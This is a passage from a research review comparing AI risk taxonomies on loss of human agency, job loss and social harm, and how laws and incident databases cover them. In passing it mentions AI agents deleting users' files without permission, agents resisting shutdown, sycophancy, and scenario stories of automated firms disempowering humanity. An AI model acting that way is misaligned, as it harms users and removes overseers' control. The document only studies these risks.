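The link between loss of agency and overreliance may therefore be weak because authors see the two as unrelated, or because they see them as so similar that one entry is enough. The definitions support the second explanation at least partly, since Slattery and colleagues mention damage to autonomy in both. The high overlap between loss of agency and employment harm is also no reason to merge them, since 18 sets of authors thought each deserved its own entry.

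The repository assigns each risk to only one subdomain, which can also hide overlap. Shelby and colleagues discuss technological unemployment, but the coders didn't mark their taxonomy for employment harm, probably because they gave a different code to the wider subcategory that includes unemployment. They also didn't mark Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 taxonomy for loss of agency, although "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms" is one of its main headings. If the coders had added these two marks, 20 documents would be marked for both loss of agency and employment harm instead of 18, compared with 11.6 expected by chance.

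The documents are also not independent, because authors borrow categories and publish new versions of their own lists. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the 13 documents that include employment harm but not loss of agency. Counting those three as one would make little difference to the result, but nobody has traced how much the rest borrow.

### A taxonomy built from Reddit posts

Taxonomies that borrow from each other will agree more than taxonomies built separately. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, built one without using any existing list. They used a Google language model to process posts on the discussion site Reddit, in roughly these steps:

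1. The model read 5.7 million posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and picked out 575,000 about harm from AI.
2. It summarized each post and extracted short descriptions of the problem, such as "API token leaks".
3. It merged similar descriptions until about 43,000 remained.
4. It arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

Two researchers then looked for each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains in the result. They agreed on 21 of the 24 before discussing the rest. The Reddit taxonomy fully covers 13 subdomains, partly covers eight and does not cover three (power centralization, environmental harm, and the welfare of AI systems). The subdomains closest to loss of agency, labour displacement and social disruption came out like this:

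| MIT subdomain | Coverage | Matching Reddit subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of agency | Partial | Runaway actions by AI agents; addiction, dependency and over-reliance; no human to appeal to |
| Overreliance | Full | Addiction, dependency and over-reliance; severe mental health crises |
| Employment harm | Full | Job displacement; biased hiring tools; unfair algorithmic management of gig workers |
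| Devaluation of human effort | Full | Job displacement; use of personal data for training without consent; imitation of artists' styles; copying of code |
| Loss of consensus reality | Full | Biased recommendations; floods of low-quality AI content |
| Power centralization | None | None |

Loss of agency is spread over three subcategories, each under a different main heading. Dependency, listed under psychological distress, matches one of the four senses of lost agency, dependence. The lack of anyone to appeal to, listed under platform governance, matches another, delegation. The third subcategory, runaway actions, is a doubtful match. It covers cases such as an AI agent deleting a user's files without permission, which are closer to a small-scale loss of control over software than to a lost say in important decisions.

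Rowe and colleagues' taxonomy of Reddit posts leaves out collective disempowerment and power centralization. They found some posts on the subjects it leaves out, but too few for a subcategory, so the omissions don't mean that Reddit users never think about these harms. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing, and someone who has lost a little influence over the economy, along with everyone else, has no particular incident to report.

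"Full coverage" is also generous in places. The MIT definition of loss of consensus reality includes weaker social cohesion and damaged politics. Rowe and colleagues match this category to filter bubbles and low-quality content, but they put the subcategory that mentions trust in democratic institutions under deliberate disinformation.

Rowe and colleagues use "autonomy" in yet another way, to mean employees' say over how they work. Many posts come from employees who have to correct the results of AI tools because their managers insist on using them without understanding their limits. Most of these posts belong to a subcategory on exaggerated claims by AI companies, which the crosswalk matches to the MIT repository's "competitive dynamics". The crosswalk's entry for loss of agency therefore leaves out this loss of autonomy at work.

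Harms that only Reddit users describe have no row in the crosswalk, so Rowe and colleagues discuss them separately. About 8,500 posts express grief after a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent in the expert taxonomies they reviewed. The nearest MIT category is probably overreliance, but that label would attribute the harm to the user's attachment, when the immediate cause was the company's decision.

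The taxonomy reflects Reddit's users, who are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and it depends on how a language model grouped the problems. In a sample of 100 posts, only 70% of those the model selected in the initial filtering were about harm from AI. The crosswalk is still useful evidence, because a method that did not draw on earlier taxonomies produced a clear category for employment harm but no single category for loss of agency.

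### Exact, close, broad and related matches

Rowe and colleagues' three grades show how much of an MIT category the Reddit taxonomy covers, but not how any two categories relate. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) comes with software that records the relations between categories in more detail. The atlas is a taxonomy that, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain, sorts risks by where they originate. Its five groups are training data, inference (the running of a model), output, non-technical causes and AI agents.

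The software puts IBM's taxonomy into a knowledge graph, a network of linked entries, together with the MIT repository, AIR 2024, NIST's framework and a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. Each link between two risks follows a shared format called the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings. Files in this format usually use the same five grades as the Eticas crosswalk. The examples here are illustrations, not entries from IBM's graph:

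| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two categories are interchangeable for nearly all purposes | The entry on traditional social order in versions 1.0 and 2.0 of China's framework |
| Close | They are interchangeable for some purposes | NIST's Human-AI Configuration and the MIT repository's overreliance |
| Broad | The second category is wider than the first | Job displacement in the Reddit taxonomy, and employment harm in the MIT repository |
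| Narrow | The second category is narrower than the first | The same pair in reverse |
| Related | They are connected, but neither contains the other | Runaway actions by AI agents, and loss of agency in the MIT repository |

In a graph of several taxonomies, if A matches B exactly and B matches C exactly, then A matches C. This inference doesn't hold for close matches. NIST's Human-AI Configuration is close to overreliance in the MIT repository, which is close to addiction and dependency in the Reddit taxonomy. But NIST's category also covers a doctor's distrust of a good diagnostic tool, which is not an addiction.

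Mistakes in the links can have practical consequences because the software also connects risks to recommended actions and to detectors, which look for problems automatically. For example, a bank that wants to address loss of agency might follow a wrong link to Human-AI Configuration and train its staff to check the lending system's output more carefully. That would help, but rejected applicants would still have no way to appeal.

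Differences in how taxonomies sort risks also limit how many categories can match exactly. Slattery and colleagues' table marks IBM's taxonomy as covering 16 of the 24 MIT subdomains, including loss of agency, overreliance and employment harm. But one of IBM's main headings, such as "output", could contain risks from several MIT domains, so close and exact matches are much more likely between individual entries than between headings.

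### Research on AI ethics and AI safety

Categories can also differ because separate groups of researchers wrote them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers come from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no such conferences, so the safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

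They drew up a list of risks for each field, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then labelled every paper with up to three risks, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. The entries closest to the harms discussed here were as follows, with the number of papers in brackets:

| Harm | Ethics list | Safety list |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to workers | Algorithmic management and surveillance (22); abuse of data workers (16); job displacement and wage polarization (15); deskilling (9) | None |
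| Loss of agency | Too much or too little trust in AI (105); obstacles to challenging automated decisions (97); emotional dependency (17) | Sycophancy, or flattering the user (5) |
| Harm to social order | Erosion of civic discourse and social justice (127); erosion of shared knowledge (85); polarization (19) | Accumulative systemic risks (114); political destabilization and AI-assisted coups (20) |

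Neither list has an entry called loss of agency or autonomy. The ethics list divides the harm into smaller problems, much as the Reddit taxonomy does. The safety list has entries on AI agents that resist shutdown and on systems that improve themselves, but these concern people's control over AI rather than over their own lives.

A harm can be common in taxonomies even when the AI researchers who write and read them seldom study it. Employment harm appears in 43% of the documents in the MIT repository, but the four entries on work cover at most 62 of the 3,555 papers, or less than 2%. People writing general lists of risks add a line on jobs for completeness, while few researchers at these conferences and laboratories make jobs their main subject. Economists study employment too, but they mostly publish elsewhere.

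Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields overlap on seven subjects, including interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its output), unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. None of the seven is about work, agency or social order. They also used a language model to classify how each paper treats the other field, and checked 272 of the classifications themselves. More than 95% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field's positions, so the two fields have had little chance to agree on terms.

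The lists' labels are based on titles and abstracts, so a paper that discusses unemployment only in its final pages would not be counted under that topic. Nobody independently checked the labels. The main headings of the ethics list come from Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 taxonomy, an earlier version of the one behind the MIT repository, so any similarity between the ethics list and the repository is partly due to their shared origin.

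Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields could develop a shared framework in which today's biased algorithms and a future loss of control are points on one continuum of unequal power and lost human agency. This might help researchers cooperate, but it would be less useful as a category in a taxonomy, because it would put a rejected job applicant and an AI system that resists shutdown under the same heading.

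### One benefits agency, four classifications

Applying several taxonomies to one case shows what these overlaps and gaps mean in practice. Suppose a government agency replaces 280 of its 300 disability benefits caseworkers with an AI agent that reads applications and decides who gets paid. Rejected claimants receive a letter without reasons and cannot contest the decision. The remaining 20 caseworkers are supposed to review the agent's decisions, but after a few months they approve everything.

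The case involves labour displacement and two kinds of lost agency. Here is how a coder might classify each part under four of the taxonomies covered so far:

| Part of the case | MIT repository | China's framework 2.0 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | NIST profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 caseworkers lose their jobs | Inequality and employment quality | Derivative risk: falling demand for labour | Systemic risk: labour market | Not among the twelve risks; the introduction mentions labour markets |
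| Claimants cannot contest decisions | Loss of human agency and autonomy | No close entry; an appendix asks that people keep the final decision at critical stages | No close category; human autonomy is the nearest | No close category |
| Remaining staff defer to the agent | Overreliance and unsafe use | Derivative risk: weaker ability to learn, research and create independently (a loose match) | Systemic risk: human autonomy | Human-AI Configuration |

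The job losses are easy to place in three of the four taxonomies. The staff's deference fits all four, though it fits the Chinese entry only loosely, because that entry concerns people's abilities and the caseworkers may still be able to judge a claim.

The claimants' problem has a clear place only in the MIT repository. Even there, a coder could choose "lack of transparency or interpretability" instead, since the letters give no reasons. The other three have categories for related problems, such as discrimination, but the decisions could be impossible to contest without being biased. This gap exists despite interest in the problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection includes 97 papers on obstacles to challenging automated decisions, and Rowe and colleagues found enough posts about having no human to appeal to for a separate subcategory.

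How much the taxonomies agree also depends on which level a researcher compares. At the level of main headings, the Chinese framework groups the job losses and the staff's deference together as derivative risks, and the safety report groups them together as systemic risks. The MIT repository separates them into socioeconomic harm and human-computer interaction. One level down, all three have separate entries for work and for effects on people's judgement.

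A small change in the facts could change how the case is classified. If the agent often misread medical records and refused valid claims, that would be a malfunction in the safety report's classification, under unreliability, and the MIT repository has a subdomain for lack of capability or robustness. The claimants would still be without money and unable to appeal, but a coder who recorded only the technical fault would omit their loss of agency.

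The counts of overlapping harms would also depend on how the case was written up. If a document listed the case's three parts separately, the MIT coders would have three entries, and the document would add one to the overlap between each pair of harms. If it described the whole case in one sentence, as "automation of welfare decisions", they would have one entry with one code, and the document would add nothing to any overlap.

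## Why do the taxonomies divide the same harms differently?

Of the four taxonomies compared on the benefits agency case, only the MIT repository had a clear place for claimants who could not contest a decision. An explanation of such differences has to cover both why some taxonomies leave a harm out and why those that include it put it under different headings. The taxonomies may differ because some sort by cause and others by effect, because some count harm to individuals and others harm to whole societies, or because some admit only severe harm. Their authors may also have had different mandates, read different material, or taken headings from earlier work.

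### Sorting by cause or by effect

The causal taxonomy in *Astra* (2026) groups overreliance with deliberate disinformation because both arise when people use a system. The MIT repository's list of harms puts overreliance under human-computer interaction and disinformation under malicious actors. Each placement is correct under its own taxonomy's rules. Slattery and colleagues found it so hard to combine the two kinds of scheme that they built two taxonomies instead of one.

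The choice between sorting by cause and sorting by effect can't be the whole explanation, because taxonomies that sort by effect also disagree with each other. Google DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy and the one by Abercrombie and colleagues both have a heading for autonomy, but only Google DeepMind's puts manipulation there. Abercrombie and colleagues put it under psychological harm.

### Sorting by who is accountable

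Another way to sort by cause is to look at who is accountable. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, do this for "societal-scale" harms, which affect a whole society or a very large number of people. Their taxonomy is a tree of yes-or-no questions:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the AI technology? If not, the harm is a case of *diffusion of responsibility*.
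2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, they showed *willful indifference*.
5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If so, the harm is *state weaponization*, and if not, *criminal weaponization*.

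Critch and Russell illustrate the first four types with fictional stories, several of which involve lost jobs or lost agency:

| Type | Story | Effect on work | Effect on agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Competing companies automate until they need nothing from people | Almost all jobs disappear | Humanity depends on the companies and cannot stop them |
| Bigger than expected | A free advice chatbot becomes far more popular than its makers planned | Groups of friends quit their jobs, and unemployment rises | Over half of people in their twenties regularly take one system's advice |
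| Worse than expected | Governments use AI to mediate their negotiations | None described | Governments come to depend on the software for foreign affairs |
| Willful indifference | A company profits when its users cause each other problems that only its tools can solve | None described | Users come to need the company's tools |

Neither job loss nor lost agency has a branch of its own. If one developer's product puts a million people out of work, the type of harm depends on what the developer expected. It is willful indifference if the developer foresaw a substantial risk to society and sold the product anyway, and a worse-than-expected impact if the developer expected everyone to benefit. This distinction is useful for assigning blame but poorly suited to measuring job losses. The questions also concern the technology's creator, although an employer who bought the technology usually makes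 the decision to dismiss staff.

In the story about automated companies, the main harm comes after the job losses. Most workers leave with generous severance pay, and the average quality of life improves in almost every country. Later, the companies trade mostly with each other, have no further reason to serve people, and use up the farmland and water that people need. A coder who read only the early pages might choose labour displacement, while one who read to the end would probably choose loss of agency or extinction.

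The tree is exhaustive because every answer leads to another question or to a type. Safety engineers use the same logic in fault tree analysis to check that they have covered every possible failure. Critch and Russell point out that being exhaustive doesn't make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive. They think a taxonomy should reveal new risks or suggest remedies. Their category for diffuse responsibility does both, because it draws attention to harms that no single company could prevent, and they propose institutions that would monitor how algorithms interact across the economy.

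### Risks, mechanisms and causes

Galdon Clavell and colleagues offer a less charitable explanation, that most taxonomies mix risks, mechanisms and causes. In their terms, a risk is an abstract harm, such as worse outcomes for a protected group. A mechanism is a concrete way that harm appears, such as a service that people with disabilities cannot use. A cause is what produces the harm, such as unrepresentative training data. An auditor needs to distinguish them because the risk determines what to measure, the mechanism where to look, and the cause what to recommend. The researchers compare this with medicine, which separates diseases from symptoms and treatments.

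The charge is easy to support with examples like "dataset bias" and "discriminatory outcomes", where one clearly leads to the other. It is harder to apply to three terms that matter for agency and social order, because each can describe a mechanism or a harm:

| Term | As a mechanism | As a harm in itself |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Nurses stop checking a system and miss its mistakes | Someone becomes so attached to a chatbot that they cannot cope without it |
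| Delegation | Officials let a system decide claims, and it refuses valid ones | People can no longer take back decisions that they want to make |
| Power concentration | A dominant AI company raises its prices | Citizens have no way to refuse or remove whoever controls the AI systems |

Galdon Clavell and colleagues are right that the MIT repository, the largest collection in the field, mixes these roles in its definitions of three terms. Its definition of overreliance includes both dependence on AI systems and the harm that follows when people use them in an emergency. Its category for loss of agency is named after a harm, but the definition starts with delegation, which is one way the harm can come about. Its definition of power centralization starts with concentrated power, then moves to unfair benefits and then to inequality.

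Their own taxonomy has the same difficulty. Its "Autonomy and Agency" category covers overreliance, automation bias, deskilling and loss of meaningful human control. Automation bias is one way people come to rely too much on a system, and deskilling often results from relying on it. However, they describe this category as "emerging" and have not yet published it in full.

Even with more careful editing, taxonomies would still divide some harms differently, because whether concentrated power is a harm or only a cause of harm depends on what someone thinks is bad in itself. An economist might object to it only if prices rise, while a believer in democracy might object even if the powerful company treated everyone well. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* tries to settle such questions by basing its list of harms on several ethical theories. This makes its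 assumptions visible, but people who reject those theories will still classify harms differently.

### How many people, and how much harm

Taxonomies also differ in whether they describe a harm as happening to a person, a group or a society. The taxonomy that Rowe and colleagues built from Reddit posts lists job displacement under financial harm, along with scams, debt collection and unexpected bills. Shelby and colleagues put technological unemployment among harms to society. Reddit posts tend to be about individual, everyday experiences, and a lost job and a stolen deposit have a lot in common for the person affected, though someone studying a national economy would be unlikely to group them together.

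The level of harm, individual or societal, explains less of the difference between taxonomies where authors apply it inconsistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of autonomy as a "systemic" risk, although most of the evidence concerns individuals. Critch and Russell deliberately blur the levels by counting harms to individuals as societal-scale once enough people suffer them, but they do not say how many.

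Some authors also require a minimum amount of harm. Critch and Russell's tree excludes a single clerk losing a job but would probably include ten million clerks losing theirs. A threshold like this is a good explanation for why a taxonomy omits some harms.

The scale of harm a taxonomy covers doesn't explain how it classifies those harms. Three works on harm at the largest scale describe competition that pushes organisations to hand control to AI systems, with possibly catastrophic results for humanity. Hendrycks and Mazeika classify this as "enfeeblement", the UK government's 2023 paper as "loss of control", and Critch and Russell as "diffusion of responsibility".

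### What the author's job requires

What counts as a risk can depend on an author's mandate. Golpayegani and colleagues compare the EU AI Act's definition with that of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes voluntary standards for industry. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and mainly concerns health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad.

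Suppose an insurer is unsure whether an AI system can replace 200 claims handlers, and the system works better than expected. Under the ISO definition, this is a favourable effect for a manager whose objective is to cut costs. The claims handlers are part of the analysis only if the insurer's objectives include their welfare. Under a definition based on harm, their losses could count as a risk whatever the insurer's objectives.

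Auditors wrote the Eticas taxonomy, and they define a subcategory as something that a single test procedure can assess. They leave out copyright and patent questions because an audit of a system cannot measure them. None of their ten main categories is about employment or concentrated power. They don't explain this omission, but testing one hiring tool could not show how AI is affecting the labour market.

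The best evidence against this explanation is that the EU's Code of Practice listed human agency in its second draft but not in its third, although the law behind the Code had not changed. A mandate limits what authors can include, but it often leaves them plenty of choice.

### What the authors read

Rao and colleagues compared three sources of risks using the MIT repository's categories. They took researchers' risks from the repository itself and news reports of harm from the AI Incident Database. For the third source, they used model cards, the notes that developers publish with their models, and found 64,116 with a section on risks. The shares were very different:

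| Kind of risk | Researchers | News reports | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 7% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 18% | 4% | Under 2% |
| Malicious use | 17% | 22% | 4% |

Slow-moving harms to society seldom make the news as single incidents, and developers mostly report what they can see when they build and test a model, such as errors and biased output. Someone who built a taxonomy from model cards alone might never think of a category for lost agency. (People coded the researchers' risks and a language model coded the rest, so small differences may not mean much. The model agreed with the human coders on 83% of the researchers' risks.)

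How researchers select their material also affects how they classify harms. Rowe and colleagues kept Reddit posts about hypothetical harms only if the writer clearly expressed distress, such as anxiety or dread. They would therefore have excluded a calm post about humanity gradually losing influence. They would have kept a frightened post on the same subject, but could easily have classified it under "AI-Induced Anxiety and Existential Distress", which would count the fear as the harm and leave the loss of influence out of the taxonomy.

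Taxonomies based on similar literature can still use different categories. The MIT repository, by Slattery and colleagues, and the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues both draw on reviews of published work in English, and Risto Uuk worked on both projects. Uuk and colleagues put harms to democracy in a separate category, while the MIT repository spreads them over several subdomains.

### Headings that outlive their reasons

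Authors often adapt an existing taxonomy, and they may keep its headings after the reasons for them no longer apply. DeepMind's researchers used human-computer interaction as a heading in their 2022 taxonomy and dropped it a year later. The MIT repository took the heading from that taxonomy and still puts loss of agency under it.

Rao and colleagues' results suggest how much the choice of headings can affect a count. They sorted developers' risks with both DeepMind's taxonomy and the MIT version, which adds a domain for failures and limitations of AI systems. About 44% of the risks fell in the MIT domain for discrimination and toxicity, but more than 62% fell under the nearest DeepMind heading, because DeepMind's taxonomy had no better category for technical failures. Anyone who used DeepMind's six headings unchanged could have concluded that developers worry mostly about bias and offensive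 content.

Authors can also inherit assumptions from earlier taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues based their causal taxonomy on one that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016. Critch and Russell object that Yampolskiy, in an earlier version of his scheme, assumed that an AI system's creators share a single intention. When many companies build many systems for different reasons, there may be no single intention to record. A coder for the MIT repository would probably choose "Other" as the intent behind a harm that results from several companies' separate plans. This may be one reason so many entries on loss of agency have that code.

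Rowe and colleagues' taxonomy is the best available test of how harms are divided when categories aren't copied from earlier taxonomies. It still separates job displacement from dependence on AI, so copying probably isn't the only reason for the division between work and agency. Earlier taxonomies may still have influenced the result, though, because the language model that grouped the posts had probably seen them in its training data, and the researchers drew on existing categories of harm when they designed the summaries the model used.

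### Which explanations fit best

A taxonomy's source material and mandate best explain why it leaves out a harm. Rao and colleagues' comparison is particularly strong evidence for the effect of source material, because they applied the same categories to different sources. There is less evidence about mandates, because authors seldom say why they left something out, though the Eticas auditors do explain why they left out copyright.

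When two taxonomies both include a harm, the largest differences in where they put it arise because one sorts by cause and the other by effect, as with the two placements of overreliance. Categories inherited from earlier taxonomies explain the odder placements. Few people starting afresh would put a whole population's loss of influence under human-computer interaction, and Slattery and colleagues document how it got there. Thresholds mostly explain why a taxonomy leaves a harm out. The level of harm is the least reliable of the six explanations, because authors apply it loosely.

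The explanations also overlap. A mandate can determine the sorting principle, because a lawmaker who has to decide whom to hold responsible has a good reason to sort by cause. Some differences are probably a matter of judgement. The *International AI Safety Report* kept the same chair and the same three main categories from 2025 to 2026, but it moved the risk of people handing decisions to AI, at least in part, from malfunctions to systemic risks. None of the six explanations accounts for that move very well.

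### One vocabulary or several?

Differences between the taxonomies may be worth keeping if they serve a purpose, but probably not if they come from habit or confusion. People who debate whether everyone should use the same vocabulary disagree mainly about how many differences there are of each kind.

The case for one vocabulary is mainly practical. If two firms audit the same hiring system and one reports a problem with "autonomy" while the other reports a problem with "reliability", a regulator can't tell whether they found the same thing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that this makes it hard for regulators to compare audits, and that clients don't know what an audit covers. Slattery and colleagues quote a 2022 US-EU roadmap that calls shared terms and taxonomies "essential". Rao and colleagues want a standard format that gives, for every risk, at least the situation and context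 in which harm might occur. One developer's entry in their catalogue reads "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud, propaganda or something harmless.

Several taxonomies can be useful because people use them for different jobs. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, whose 2013 method for building taxonomies Slattery and colleagues cite, advise starting with the purpose and the intended users. They think a useful taxonomy should be concise and comprehensive, among other things, but these two aims conflict. The Eticas taxonomy has 70 active subcategories, and a typical audit covers between ten and thirty of them. A researcher looking for neglected risks would want all 1,725 entries in the MIT repository, which are too many for an auditor to plan a test around.

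A single list would also make its omissions matter more. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classifications such as the international list of diseases, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that every category favours some points of view and hides others. If every government had used only NIST's twelve generative AI risks in 2024, officials would have had no category for jobs lost to AI. When several taxonomies are in use, someone comparing them can at least notice the gap.

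Despite their complaint, Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that the field needs multiple frameworks and a way to translate between them. Golpayegani and colleagues have built something similar. They thought an exhaustive taxonomy acceptable to everyone was impractical, partly because so many groups would have to agree on it, so they separated a small set of core concepts, which describe how a risk unfolds, from a longer vocabulary that others can extend. The core barely changed while the AI Act went through seven versions, although the vocabulary kept growing.

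Four of the core concepts are the source of a risk, the risk itself, its direct consequence, and its impact on people, society or the environment. The benefits agency's problem could go into such a record like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | An AI agent decides claims without giving reasons |
| Risk | Claimants may be unable to contest a wrong decision |
| Consequence | The agency refuses valid claims and does not correct them |
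| Impact | Claimants lose income and any say in the decision |

An engineer could group such records by source and a social policy researcher could group them by impact, so neither would have to adopt the other's headings. This compromise seems the most promising because it keeps the useful differences between the taxonomies and makes the accidental ones easier to find.

It would still need a much better vocabulary for effects. Golpayegani and colleagues' published list has 44 sources of risk but only four consequences and five impacts. People would also have to agree on where each entry goes, since the economist would record concentrated power as a source of risk and the democrat would record it as an impact.

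## Does a harm's category affect whether laws and incident records cover it?

Researchers now use the MIT repository's categories to sort laws and incident reports as well as lists of risks. Few of the laws or incident reports cover loss of agency or harm to employment. Lawmakers and journalists may be neglecting these harms, but the low numbers could also come from what the collections leave out or how a language model applies the categories.

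### How a language model rated the laws

The laws come from AGORA, an archive maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It contains more than 1,000 laws, bills, regulations, standards and similar documents, mostly from the US federal government. CSET includes only documents that deal directly with AI, so it usually leaves out general redundancy laws, even if they protect people who lose their jobs to AI.

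The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model score each document on each of the 24 subdomains:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The document does not mention the risk |
| 2 | It mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures |
| 3 | It sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more |

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scores a document above 1 only if it addresses the risk itself. A bill that creates an AI regulator doesn't count towards "governance failure" unless it describes how regulation might fail. By the same rule, a bill that requires a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis could score 1 for loss of agency if it mentions only patient safety, even though it would leave the decision to the doctor.

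CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are very few for testing 24 categories, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative is still working on a systematic validation.

An April 2026 update replaced a five-point scale with the present three-point one and revised the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary of the update in the newsletter Learn By Doing With Steven, adds that only 44% of the binding laws in the archive are in force, while 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals. The scores therefore measure how often lawmakers write about a risk, not how well the law protects anyone.

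The model also has trouble with "governance failure," one of the most common categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier page of results, warned that the model interpreted the category too poorly for its high ranking to be reliable. The category still ranks near the top of the current results, where the initiative warns that the model tends to overestimate coverage in documents that use the language of governance.

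### What the federal documents mention

Across the whole archive, the most common subdomains are security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The rarest include AI welfare, the devaluation of human effort and power centralization. Hung and colleagues counted mentions in the 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Security vulnerabilities appear in 332 of them, governance failure in 267 and lack of robustness in 261. The subdomains closest to agency, work and social order are much rarer:

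| Subdomain | Federal documents | With detailed measures | Share of federal documents | Share of documents in the MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 | 19% | 51% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 | 12% | 33% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 | 9% | 34% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 41 | 12 | 6% | 16% |
| Inequality and employment quality | 36 | 7 | 5% | 44% |
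| Power centralization | 21 | 1 | 3% | 41% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 2% | 32% |

Some of the drop from taxonomies to laws is expected because laws have narrower subjects. The average federal document mentions about four of the 24 subdomains, while the average taxonomy covers about eight, so the share of documents that mention a typical subdomain should fall by roughly half. The shares for disinformation, overreliance and consensus reality each fall to a little over a third of their taxonomy levels, and the share for loss of agency falls to just over a quarter. Employment harm falls to about an eighth, and power centralization and devaluation each fall to less than a tenth.

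The MIT domain that includes these three economic subdomains also covers governance failure and "competitive dynamics" (the race between AI developers), which appears in 251 documents. A reader who saw only the domain's total could conclude that Congress and federal agencies frequently write about socioeconomic and environmental harm. Hung and colleagues think the race and governance failure relate more to the safety of AI systems, while the rarely mentioned subdomains raise questions of fairness and distribution that are hard to agree on.

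*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) found a similar pattern when it scored 21 laws, company policies and other instruments against 29 risks, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. These are one person's scores, but they use a different list of risks. Franklin gives Anthropic's safety policy 2.3 for alignment and control and 0.3 for economic risks. The policy is about severe dangers from the company's own models, so the low economic score is less of a failing than it may appear.

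### How incidents get a category

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that sorts the incidents in the AI Incident Database in two steps:

1. A version of Claude Sonnet summarizes the reports on an incident, lists the harms, and assigns a domain, a subdomain and a cause.
2. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of each harm. It sees only the structured list from the first step, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.

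Spot checks suggest that about 20% of incidents have a severity rating one or two points away from what a person would give. Mylius reports no such figure for the subdomains. The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including financial loss, violations of rights and harm to democratic norms. It has no category for lost work or lost agency, so a clerk's dismissal would probably be rated as a financial loss.

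The AI Incident Database shows results for 988 incidents, of which 948 fall in the five domains for discrimination, privacy, misinformation, malicious actors and system failures. The other 40, or 4%, fall in the domains for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm. These two domains also cover overreliance, environmental harm and several other subdomains, so loss of agency and employment harm together probably make up much less than 4% of incidents.

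Loss of agency and employment harm also make up small shares of other collections. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, six other subdomains account for 76% of incidents, so each of these two must be below 6%.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines three databases into 9,001 incidents and studies 1,901 that involve companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its figures imply that between 84 and 99 of the 1,901, or about 5%, are employment harm. This share is probably higher than in the full collection, because the smaller set leaves out most incidents caused by unidentified scammers and other malicious actors. The paper's coding is also better tested. On 100 incidents, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with a human coder at 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by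 chance.

### Why slow harms rarely become incidents

Incident databases record single events, and Li and colleagues point out that AIAAIC, one of the main databases, defines an incident as "sudden". Dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion are therefore probably undercounted, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

In the invented example from earlier, a benefits agency replaced most of its caseworkers with an AI agent. A newspaper might report on a claimant who lost her home after the agent misread her medical records. The database would then include an incident, which the model would probably classify as a lack of robustness. It wouldn't include the thousands of other claimants who have nobody to appeal to, or the remaining caseworkers who gradually stopped checking the agent's work. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*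 (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) acknowledges that each incident gets only one domain although many involve several. Even the reported case would therefore add nothing to the count for loss of agency.

This explains the low figure for agency better than the one for employment. The dismissal of 280 caseworkers happens on a particular day and could easily make the news. But whoever decides what to include in the incident records may see it as the employer's decision rather than harm caused by an AI system.

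Editors of incident databases can choose to include slower harms. By September 2024, AIAAIC had 411 "issues" alongside its 1,009 incidents, and it pays particular attention to broader effects such as job displacement, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

### Harms that cost companies money

Companies registered with the SEC must tell investors about risks that could matter to them. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether each company's filings had mentioned the relevant MIT subdomain before the incident or in the next filing after it. The share of incidents whose subdomain the company never mentioned varies enormously:

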